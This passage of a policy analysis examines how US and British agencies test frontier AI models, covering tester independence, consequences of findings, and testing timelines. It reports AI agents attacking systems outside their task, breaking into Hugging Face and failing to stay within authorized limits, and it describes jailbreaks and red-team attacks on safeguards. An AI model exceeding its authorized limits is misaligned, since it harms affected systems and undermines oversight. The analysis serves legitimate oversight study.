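- It first reproduces one of the company's own results. CAISI did this with a public science test, to make sure that V4 Pro's lower scores elsewhere did not come from a faulty setup.
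- It chooses its tests before it knows the results. Otherwise it could drop those that gave an inconvenient answer.
- Its tests still separate strong models from weak ones. A page of scores near 100 percent says little about the testers.
- It examines what a model did along the way. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told AP that a check on whether an agent had booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake earlier in the process.
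- It admits errors that outsiders could not have found, as UK AISI did with the configuration error in Zero Energy.

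## Independence of the testers

A capable agency can still produce a misleading report if someone with power over it dislikes the result. Haven asked whether testers have the skill to find a problem and what happens once they have found one, but not whether they might be pressured to play it down or keep quiet.

When an official holds back testers' findings, the harm can be greater than if the same number were lost at random. In the invented example with 100 serious problems, the company fixed about 10 in time. Losing a quarter of the findings at random would reduce that to about 8. But an official would be most likely to hold back findings that embarrass the government or a company it favors, and some of these will be the most serious. Clean results would also become less reassuring, because outsiders could not tell whether the testers had found nothing or someone had silenced them.

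Pressure on testers can come from the companies or from political leaders, and an agency may be well protected against one but unprotected against the other.

### Ties to the companies

A company that shares its models voluntarily can stop. An agency that hopes to receive the next model therefore has a reason to be lenient with the current one, perhaps by accepting a shorter test or raising a problem only in private. OpenAI kept cooperating with UK AISI after an unflattering result, which is reassuring but only one case.

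Taxpayers fund both CAISI and UK AISI, so neither agency depends on fees from the companies it tests. The auditors planned under the White House accord will be less independent because each company is to hire its own, as CNA reported. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in an AP interview what role government testing would play if companies arrange their own evaluations. One answer is that government testers don't risk their income if they displease a company.

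Companies can still influence the power and budget of the agency that tests them. In June 2026 OpenAI was among the companies talking to officials about preserving CAISI's power, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, and it has also asked for more funding for the agency. OpenAI may sincerely want a competent tester, but an agency that relies on a company to defend its budget risks losing that support if it displeases the company.

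Staff also have their own ties to AI companies. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, as Transformer noted in July. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that month that the agency should attract talented people for "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Testers on short tours will soon need other jobs, and their most likely employers include the companies whose models they have just tested.

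An agency can manage conflicts of interest by requiring staff to sell their shares in AI companies, stay out of decisions about a former employer, and wait before joining a company they have tested. Excluding people who have worked in industry would be a mistake, since they know best where a developer's own tests are likely to be weak.

### Changes at the top of CAISI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then replaced him within days. Transformer wrote that the White House had removed him four days into his tenure. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) cited unnamed sources who said Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. The department confirmed the replacement, so the two accounts differ mainly on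 whether Burns had started work and who made the decision.

The evidence about the motive is weaker. The Wall Street Journal reported that some unnamed officials thought the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* relays a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realizing that Burns had worked for the company. The Commerce Department said only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

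A more innocent explanation is that a director whose last employer was Anthropic would have had a conflict of interest when judging Anthropic and its rivals. But Burns could have stayed out of those decisions, and CAISI kept Christiano despite his past at OpenAI. This makes it more likely that the objection was to Anthropic in particular, though a director has more influence than a head of safety. Whatever the reason, a remaining tester who believes Burns lost his job because of a link to Anthropic may hesitate to report that an Anthropic model is safe.

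Fall's departure is much weaker evidence of political pressure. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported his resignation on July 20, citing two unnamed sources. A department spokesperson confirmed that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would take over as acting director. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported that the administration did not say why Fall had left. It also noted that CAISI was missing from Gold Eagle, a White House program launched that month to coordinate reports of software flaws. Fall may have been frustrated by his agency's lack of influence, but nobody has said so publicly.

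The White House's role in running the agency seems to have grown gradually. On October 12 The Information, citing a senior Commerce Department official, reported that Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to co-manage CAISI. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal. The three senior CAISI officials who would move to the White House under the October plan would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's summary of the article.

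AP's report of November 8 describes a looser arrangement, in which CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials. This could be an early stage of the October plan or a substitute for it, and no one has since confirmed the move itself. The two reports partly support each other, since The Information quoted a current official defending closer control and AP relied on former officials, but every source is anonymous. Neither report claims that the White House changed a test result, although officials had already halted CAISI's public reports in June.

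Cairncross, one of the two White House managers, then lost his job. On November 19 Trump chose Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to replace him, according to the White House's *President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director* (2026). Matishak (2026) writes in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* that the president's chief of staff, Stephen Miller, had reportedly argued that Cairncross lacked the credentials for the post. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Cairncross had also clashed with other officials over how to oversee AI models, but does not give this as the reason for his removal.

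It is unclear whether Davies also took over his part in managing CAISI. When reporting lines are informal, outsiders can't tell who is supervising the testers. A statute could specify who does and protect the director from arbitrary dismissal. In July a House committee unanimously approved a bill to give CAISI a basis in law.

Political supervision can give companies another way to influence the testers. AP noted that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, Trump's first two senior AI advisers, were venture capitalists. It also reported that critics feared officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the industry.

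### The NSA director's double role

Executive Order 14409 raises a different problem, because the director of the NSA helps write the classified test and then decides which models meet the threshold. A policy memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* makes this objection. The director develops the test with the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, on behalf of the Secretary of War (the administration's name for the defense secretary).

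According to the memo, the double role means no outside experts can catch mistakes. If the NSA wrongly designates a harmless model, the developer faces delays and the government wastes time. If the NSA misses a dangerous one, the model may go on sale without the necessary safeguards. Developers also have less reason to volunteer for a test when they can't examine it or check that the NSA treats every company alike.

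Many bodies, such as UK AISI, both design tests and interpret the results. The NSA's double role is more worrying because its tests, passing threshold and assessments are secret, so outsiders could not tell an honest mistake from a favor or a punishment.

The policy analyst Juan Londoño has warned that officials could use such discretion against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic is the obvious example. It refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security", as Mitchell reported. The NSA, which is part of Hegseth's department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, so it would be judging a supplier in conflict with its own department.

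The NSA could abuse its discretion by designating a disfavored company's model on weak evidence. The company would then face pressure to give the government up to 30 days' access and to release the model in stages, while a rival with a similar model could launch at once. The framework is voluntary, so the company could refuse, but the government has other powers. In June, for example, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The NSA could also abuse its discretion by sparing a favored company, which would be harder to detect because that company would have no reason to complain.

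There is no public evidence that the NSA has done either. The June restrictions show how hard it is to establish a political motive. Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026) attributes much of the trouble to personalities and poor communication, and quotes a White House official as saying that the Pentagon dispute was "completely unrelated". Officials would probably deny a political motive even if they had one. But the government lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks, after discussions with Anthropic about the jailbreak. This fits a real security concern better than a plan to punish the company.

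CAISI's part in the affair suggests that officials can ignore a test, so they may not need to distort it. CAISI appears to have tested one of the models days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on a decision shaped by political advisers and business leaders. The later technical discussions involved the NSA, Cairncross, Kratsios's office and the Treasury's chief information officer, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

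The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes giving the testing to federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These are nonprofit institutions that work for the government under long-term contracts. The centers would report whether a model exceeded each standard, fell short of it or could not be classified, and the NSA director would make the final decision. The memo suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year.

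The memo's proposal would protect the testing from AI companies better than from the Pentagon. The centers it proposes to use would take no money from AI developers, but the Defense Department sponsors them. The main benefit would be a written record. If an NSA director overruled the testers, a congressional committee with the right clearances could find out and ask why.

### What closeness to the White House can bring

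AP also reported the view that a closer relationship with Trump's White House could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Some evidence supports this. Krishnan was part of the team that helped persuade Google, Microsoft and xAI to give the government early access to their models, according to PYMNTS's *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs* (2026). Kratsios backed more resources for CAISI at the July hearing. The bill before Congress would provide $20 million a year, and its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thought the agency would eventually need about $100 million. In November, however, the budget was still $10 million.

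The argument about coordination is stronger. CAISI had tested a model at the center of the June dispute but had little influence on the outcome. If its officials had worked alongside the president's advisers, they might at least have been able to explain what their results meant.

Testers can be close to political leaders and still publish results that their partners would rather not see, as UK AISI has continued to do. In July 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ had become its interim director in September 2025. Transformer linked the institute's influence partly to such connections.

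But an adviser can take the testers' findings to the prime minister without the prime minister supervising the testers. A supervisor can tell testers which models to examine and when to stop. CAISI could send someone to every relevant White House meeting without letting the White House approve its conclusions. The need for coordination is therefore a reason to share information, but not to hand over control of the findings.

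### A condition on expertise and accountability

Independence works better as a condition on expertise and accountability than as a fifth criterion, though a separate criterion would at least remind readers to consider it. Independence alone gives no protection, since an agency that is free to speak but unable to test a model has nothing useful to report. It matters because it lets readers trust what skilled testers say and believe that the government or company is responding to their evidence.

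A separate grade would also reveal little. An agreement can bar a company from vetoing a report, but the company and the agency cannot promise that a president won't interfere with the agency's director. Most arrangements would therefore score poorly for their promises, however well the government behaved. In practice, much of the American evidence comes from unnamed officials, and their accounts cannot raise a grade above 1.

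A reader can apply the condition by limiting the practice grades. For expertise, an agency should get no more than a 2 until it has published a finding that was unwelcome to its own government or to a company whose cooperation it needs. UK AISI has done so in its report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks. CAISI has not, because its published evaluations have mostly concerned Chinese companies it has no agreement with. For accountability, a 3 should require evidence that similar findings lead to similar responses, whether or not the company is on good terms with the government.

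The limit is crude because an agency could publish one embarrassing result and withhold five others, while a new agency might be independent but have had no bad news to report yet.

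## Accountability when a test finds a problem

Findings from skilled and independent testers protect people only if someone acts on them. Haven judged the American agreements weakest on this point, because NIST had announced no consequence for a company that ignored a result. The table lists eight possible consequences, roughly in order of how much they constrain the company.

| Consequence | What happens | Example |
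|---|---|---|
| 1. Private feedback | The testers tell the company what they found | Usual practice in both countries |
| 2. Duty to reply | The company must say by a set date what it will do, even if the answer is nothing | None in the published terms |
| 3. Fix and retest | The company repairs the problem and the testers check the repair | UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in 2025 |
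| 4. Notice to other agencies | The testers warn officials who protect networks or prepare for emergencies | British cyber advice after GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy |
| 5. Publication | The agency tells the public what it found | UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks |
| 6. Delay | The company postpones the release | GPT-5.6, at the US government's request |
| 7. Restriction | The government limits who may use the model, or orders it off the market | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
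| 8. Fines | The company pays for breaking a rule | Possible under the EU's AI Act |

An agency can give feedback, warn other agencies and publish a result on its own, unless it has promised the company confidentiality. It needs either the company's cooperation or a law to get a model repaired or a release postponed, and it always needs a law to impose restrictions or fines.

The order is approximate, because a damaging public report may hurt a company more than a week's delay, especially if the company is about to sell shares to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic had both confidentially filed for stock-market listings by June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

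### Where the American and British agreements stand

The American agreements of 2024 are on the lowest step, as far as anyone outside can tell. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reports that CAISI intended to share feedback on safety improvements with the two companies, but NIST did not announce any requirement that they respond. Under the agreements of May 2026, evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part in the tests, which adds a form of notice to other agencies. The texts of the agreements are unpublished and could require more.

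Executive Order 14409 adds little accountability. The only penalties it mentions are for criminals. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it in court to challenge an unfair designation.

The British memoranda also contain no procedure for handling findings, but in practice UK AISI does much more than they set out, as the table's examples of retesting, notice and publication show.

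Anthropic has made the most detailed public promise about findings, and did so unilaterally. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government, and share its new safeguards so that officials could test them independently. But it did not define "significant" or set a deadline, and the promise applies to jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, which are only some of the problems a tester might find. Anthropic was also in a weak position, because the government had lifted its restrictions on two of the company's models only that day.

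### The weaknesses repaired in 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the two agencies. These accounts are the best evidence that voluntary testing changes products.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites and carries out tasks on a customer's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped its team understand how the product worked, and later attacked the released version. It found two new weaknesses that, under certain conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought that nobody could exploit these weaknesses, but it then built a demonstration attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one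 business day of CAISI's report.

UK AISI's work was longer and covered a different risk. In May 2025 it began attacking the safeguards meant to stop people from using ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to make biological weapons. After each round of attacks, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI tried again. The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product, and to others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining its classifiers. This work continued through the launch of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, so some of the fixes probably came before each release.

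OpenAI did not say how many of the British reports led to fixes, or how long those fixes took. The one-day figure applies only to CAISI's two findings. OpenAI does say that UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, when getting past them took sophisticated techniques. An attacker developing such techniques would also have triggered many warnings and probably lost the account.

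Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company's work with the agencies started as consultations and grew into ongoing testing, with the agencies given access to its systems at several stages of development. Early access makes problems easier to fix, because a company can redesign a safeguard before building it into a product.

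Both agencies supported the companies' accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* presented the collaboration as part of CAISI's task of protecting the private sector from AI security risks. Britain's AI Security Institute welcomed the two companies' posts and directed readers to them. The posts are unlikely to contain an outright falsehood, since the testers would have recognized it.

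Selective reporting is a bigger concern. The companies chose which findings to describe, and they were unlikely to include those they had rejected or left unrepaired in an announcement about successful cooperation. Without the total number of findings, nobody can work out what share the companies repaired. The known repairs also suited OpenAI's interests, because customers would leave a product that let strangers take over their accounts. These repairs show that OpenAI will act quickly on a finding when the repair is easy, but they don't help much in predicting whether it would delay a launch to make one.

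### Releases delayed, restricted or shelved

The American government got OpenAI to delay a release in June 2026. OpenAI had shown officials what its GPT-5.6 models could do and how it planned to launch them. At the government's request, it began on June 26 with a limited preview for trusted partners and shared their names with officials. A Bloomberg report relayed by The Stack put the number of partners at about 20. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

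It is unclear whether a test result prompted the request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) does not mention one, and OpenAI had concluded that Sol, the strongest of the models, was below the company's own "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The company complied because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks, but it objected to the process becoming permanent. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he disliked the government picking the customers.

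Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for about 18 days. Both products use the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders with fewer safeguards. The US government, UK AISI and several private organizations had spent the preceding weeks attacking Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities.

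The suspension followed a report by Amazon researchers, not any of these tests. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the report and ordered the restriction on June 12. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models.

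The Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from the models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, described it as an escalation in the use of export controls. The government's power to act therefore came from a trade law unrelated to the testing agreements.

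Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this. If CAISI did rate the original safeguards that highly, its results gave the government little reason to keep the models offline.

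On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organizations. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The word "approve" is surprising because the administration's own executive order disclaims mandatory licensing.

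In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in the company's own tests. Reuters reported the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The test result stopped the release, but no government agency had run the test, and the announced terms of the American agreements do not mention this kind of problem.

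Supporters of self-regulation can fairly cite this decision, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch without being ordered to. But OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, so the company was under unusual pressure to be careful. It also chose the tests and judged the results itself, and it was free to change its mind.

### What to settle before a test

After the models had gone offline, the government and Anthropic argued about how serious the Amazon finding was. To avoid such disputes, an agreement should state in advance what counts as a finding, who decides, and how quickly the company must respond.

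Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to judge jailbreaks. Their draft scores each one on four criteria:

- Capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools.
- Breadth, or how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponization, or how little work someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability, or how easily other people could obtain the technique.

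The Amazon finding would score low on capability gain if weaker models could do the same work. Officials might have disagreed, but they would have had to say which criterion they thought Anthropic had misjudged.

The draft measures capability gain against existing tools, so every powerful release lowers the score of later jailbreaks. After a few careless releases, a dangerous ability could count as ordinary. The criteria also apply only to jailbreaks, so they would not cover UK AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked systems outside its task, because nobody had tricked it into doing so. The companies drafting the standard sell models, so an agency should check where they set the boundaries before adopting it.

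Who decides matters just as much. A company may be tempted to call a problem minor if it is expensive to fix, while testers may not know how a repair would affect the rest of the product. One sensible division is for testers to judge how serious the problem is and whether the repair worked, and for the company to choose the repair. The agreement should also name someone to settle disputes. Testers need to be able to revise their severity rating, as CAISI's experience with ChatGPT Agent shows.

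Deadlines are most useful before anyone has been harmed. Anthropic promises to start work immediately on the most severe jailbreaks, giving the example of one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Almost any company would hurry in that situation, but it is less clear how a company would respond to a serious weakness that testers found ten days before a launch.

A clause on serious findings might require the company to reply in writing within five working days. The company could not release the model until the testers confirmed the repair or its chief executive signed a statement explaining why the release was safe anyway. If the testers did not finish checking the repair within ten days, the company could release the model. These deadlines are illustrative. Such a clause would still leave the final decision to the company, but it would create a signed record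 that a congressional committee or a court could examine if something went wrong.

### Binding powers and the White House Accord

The European Union has the powers that the American and British agreements lack. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

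The Act also allows the Commission to fine a company that refuses it access to a model, so a company cannot safely avoid a bad result by declining the test. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the Commission has examined it. The Commission can order a company to reduce a risk on the basis of an evaluation only if the evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the EU still needs good testers and a clear idea of what counts as a finding.

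The US state of Illinois will require audits from 2028. An audit requirement makes a company let someone examine it, but the public is safer only if the company must act on the result or someone else has the power to act on it.

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 is much weaker than either. The one-page text commits the signatories to "four layers of controls and audits", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord reaches only private feedback on the ladder, because each company hires its own auditor and its board decides what to do about the findings. If an auditor found a serious flaw two weeks before a launch, the board could still release the model without penalty under the accord. The Commission could order a repair for the same flaw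 and fine a company that refused.

The accord might have some indirect legal force. Days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate AI policy. Its leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. The commission could pursue a company that falsely claimed to have passed an audit, but probably not one that merely ignored its auditor's advice, since the accord mostly expresses what companies believe they should do.

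### The argument between voluntary and binding testing

Critics have objected to the American approach for opposite reasons. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who called the executive order "voluntary" and said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, complained of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and feared that officials would use such orders to gain control over AI development. The events of June support both critics. A developer could legally ignore the framework, but a government that had just forced one company's models offline could delay another company's release just by asking.

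Supporters of voluntary testing can argue that it gets problems fixed quickly. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent in one business day, whereas a formal order with a right of appeal might have taken months. Opponents can answer that OpenAI would have wanted to make that repair under any system. Legal force can also bring quick repairs, since Anthropic built its new classifier in less than three weeks while its models were offline. But that example also shows the harm of acting on a poor finding. Everyone lost access to two models, and the repair made Fable 5 more annoying for honest programmers, possibly with little gain in safety.

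A stronger argument for voluntary testing is that it encourages candor. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal rules on biological misuse and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and built special configurations for the tests. If each weakness could lead to a fine, a company would have good reason to hand over only what the law required and to send lawyers to the weekly meetings. A well-written law can reduce this problem by punishing companies that ignore a weakness and sparing those that promptly disclose and fix it, but a company that fears losing a whole release still has a reason to keep quiet.

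Voluntary terms may also bring in companies that would resist a law. Five developers have signed with CAISI although nobody could compel them to. However, Meta has not signed, and a company with poor safeguards has the most to gain by staying away. A law would bind every company that does business where it applies. Companies could keep their best models out of that market, but few would give up one as large as the European Union.

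The most serious objection to voluntary testing is that a company can ignore the results or withdraw. Supporters reply that customers, investors and legislators would notice and ask why. That pressure is real, but it depends on testers publishing reports. If OpenAI stopped cooperating with UK AISI, people might soon notice the lack of new reports. But CAISI had already stopped publishing reports on its partners, so a company could give it less access without any visible change.

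*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a gradual route to binding rules. Companies would first have to share the results of their own safety tests, and independent bodies such as the government institutes would later run tests too. Eventually, regulators could decide whether to authorize the release of high-risk models. A regulator that was not satisfied could refuse authorization or ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Belfield also suggests enforcing these rules by letting only companies that comply accumulate large numbers of advanced AI chips.

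Belfield's proposal would let a regulator hold back a model when a test is inconclusive, because the results would have to show that the model was acceptably safe. UK AISI ran short of time on parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Under Belfield's system, the regulator could have required the missing tests first. But a slow or understaffed agency would also delay harmless models. CAISI, with its $10 million budget, could easily become a bottleneck, and companies waiting to release a model would press it to finish early. A government that wants to control releases therefore has to fund enough testers before the law takes effect.

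Voluntary and binding methods can also work together. A law could require developers to submit their models, answer serious findings and allow a retest, while engineers on both sides kept working as informally as they did in 2025. On the day it had to disable Fable 5, Anthropic asked for a stronger law, one that would let the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and "grounded in technical facts". This was partly self-interest, because Anthropic would benefit if its rivals had to follow the same rules. Still, its support weakens the argument that companies will cooperate only while testing stays voluntary.

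## Implementation from model handover to release

Whether testing is voluntary or compulsory, testers must receive the unfinished model, and developers must receive the findings, before the launch date. The published agreements don't explain how this happens, so the table combines steps that agencies and companies have described with others that a complete round of testing would need.

| Step | What can stall it | Trace of a stall |
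|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice that a model is coming | The company keeps its launch date secret or brings it forward | The agency has no results at launch |
| 2. Security setup | The two sides disagree about storage, accounts or who may take part | A long gap between the agreement and the first test |
| 3. Handover | Training runs late, or another government objects | The agency tests an older version, or the system card doesn't mention it |
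| 4. Test runs | The model works badly with the agency's tools, or the agency lacks computing power | Unfinished tests, or unusually few attempts |
| 5. Analysis | The runs produce more text than the staff can read | Results that the agency calls preliminary |
| 6. Feedback | The two sides dispute how serious a problem is, or secrecy rules stop the testers from explaining it | The agency and the company describe the same problem differently |
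| 7. Repair | The fix would delay the launch or spoil the product | A finding with no stated response |
| 8. Retest | The launch date comes first | Only the company vouches for the fix |
| 9. Release | Officials ask for a delay | A small preview instead of a full launch |
| 10. Later checks | The agency has moved on to the next model | No results for updated versions |

### Rounds on the public record

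Haven saw the early steps as a planning problem. A company can fit regular handovers into its product schedule only if it knows roughly how long the agency's tests take, and the published terms don't include an estimate. The agency also has to choose which models to test. In October 2024, UK AISI said it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. It can apply that rule only if companies tell it early what they are building.

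The joint American and British evaluations of late 2024 are the earliest rounds with detailed public results. According to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet far outperformed other models in biological research, but UK AISI found several ways around its safeguards. OpenAI's o1 was about as capable overall as the company's GPT-4o but did worse on general reasoning and coding, which is odd because o1 was OpenAI's first reasoning model.

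UK AISI also found reliability and tooling problems specific to o1, which may explain some of the low scores. A model that stalls in test runs because it can't use the testers' tools properly can look less capable than it is. Raconteur mentions no repair or retest for either model.

By 2026 the later steps had become easier to see, at least in Britain. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express in May, describes UK AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. The team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. Its leader, Xander Davies, said companies try to fix what the team finds and then report back. He was describing his own team's success, but OpenAI's account of its repairs in 2025 supports him. UK AISI also published its findings on Anthropic's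 Mythos six days after the company announced the model, which would have been difficult without early access.

System cards from 2026 sometimes show where a round of testing stalled. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that UK AISI had too little time and did not finish its test, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI handed the model over late or the testers were slow.

GPT-5.6 stalled at the release step in June 2026, when OpenAI launched it as a limited preview. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, reported that the White House's offices for cyber policy and for science policy had requested the limit. It called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

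Later checks matter because testers keep building harder tests. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, but UK AISI did not report until December that the model could take over Zero Energy. The result applies to a version without cyber safeguards, so it doesn't mean customers could have done the same during those three months. But a company could use the result to decide how much protection the product needs.

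Even a complete round of testing can start too late. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI wrote that risks now emerge earlier, during development. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. An agency that first sees a model a few weeks before launch can't prevent such an incident.

### Ninety, fourteen or thirty days

Among the published American and British texts, only Executive Order 14409 specifies how long a government can examine a model before other outsiders receive it. According to the lobbying firm BGR, the draft that Trump planned to sign on May 21 allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking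 30-day government access to frontier models* refers to reports that an early draft would have made the testing mandatory.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only 84 days after Mythos 5, so under the May draft's 90-day period, the government could still have been examining one model when the next was ready.

The six-hour attack on ChatGPT suggests that fourteen days would be enough to find some problems. Someone looking for a way around a safeguard can learn from each failure and needs to succeed only once. Behavior that a model shows rarely and without encouragement takes longer to find, because testers have to repeat the same situation until it happens.

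Suppose that a model does something dangerous in 1 percent of runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in n independent runs is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 95 percent at 299 runs. If each run takes 20 hours, the total is 5,980 hours, so the testers would have to run nine in parallel to finish within 30 days. Twenty hours is realistic because it falls between the two Astra models' typical times on Zero Energy.

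Nine parallel runs would fill nearly the whole window and leave almost no time for analysis, repair or a retest. The retest would be as large as the first test, since the testers need 299 clean runs to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. The table's last column assumes that setup, analysis, feedback and repair take 15 days in total, and that the testers split the remaining time equally between the test and the retest.

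| Window | Parallel runs needed for the test alone | Parallel runs needed with other work and a full retest |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 3 | 7 |
| 30 days | 9 | 34 |
| 14 days | 19 | Impossible |

The computing may be affordable, since 299 runs would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the typical cost of a run on Zero Energy. The human work of reading the results and designing a repair is harder to speed up. Testers may also overlook the behavior when it occurs. If they recognize it only half the time, they need 598 runs instead of 299.

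Real tests can be much smaller. In a July 2026 cyber evaluation, UK AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol 35 times, which gives only about a 30 percent chance of seeing something that happens in 1 percent of runs.

Thirty days is therefore enough to look for common problems, but it is tight for rare ones if the company must also fix them and the testers must check the fixes. An agency can gain time by settling the security rules, setting up accounts and trying its tools on the previous version before it receives the model. The White House's unpublished framework may provide for such preparation.

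### When several governments want the same model

Governments can test a model one after another, at the same time or as a joint team. Taking turns takes the longest. Suppose a company plans to launch a model in 30 days and American testers go first. If they take 20 days, UK AISI has ten. If they take all 30, the company must postpone the launch or leave UK AISI to test the model after it.

If two institutes test a model at the same time, neither has to wait for the other, but the company has to support two sets of testers and protect the model in both places. Haven suggested a secure interface that could connect several companies' systems to several governments' institutes. A joint team could also avoid duplicate tests if the agencies agree on a method. According to Raconteur, OpenAI and Anthropic have both objected to the lack of standardization between the British and American institutes.

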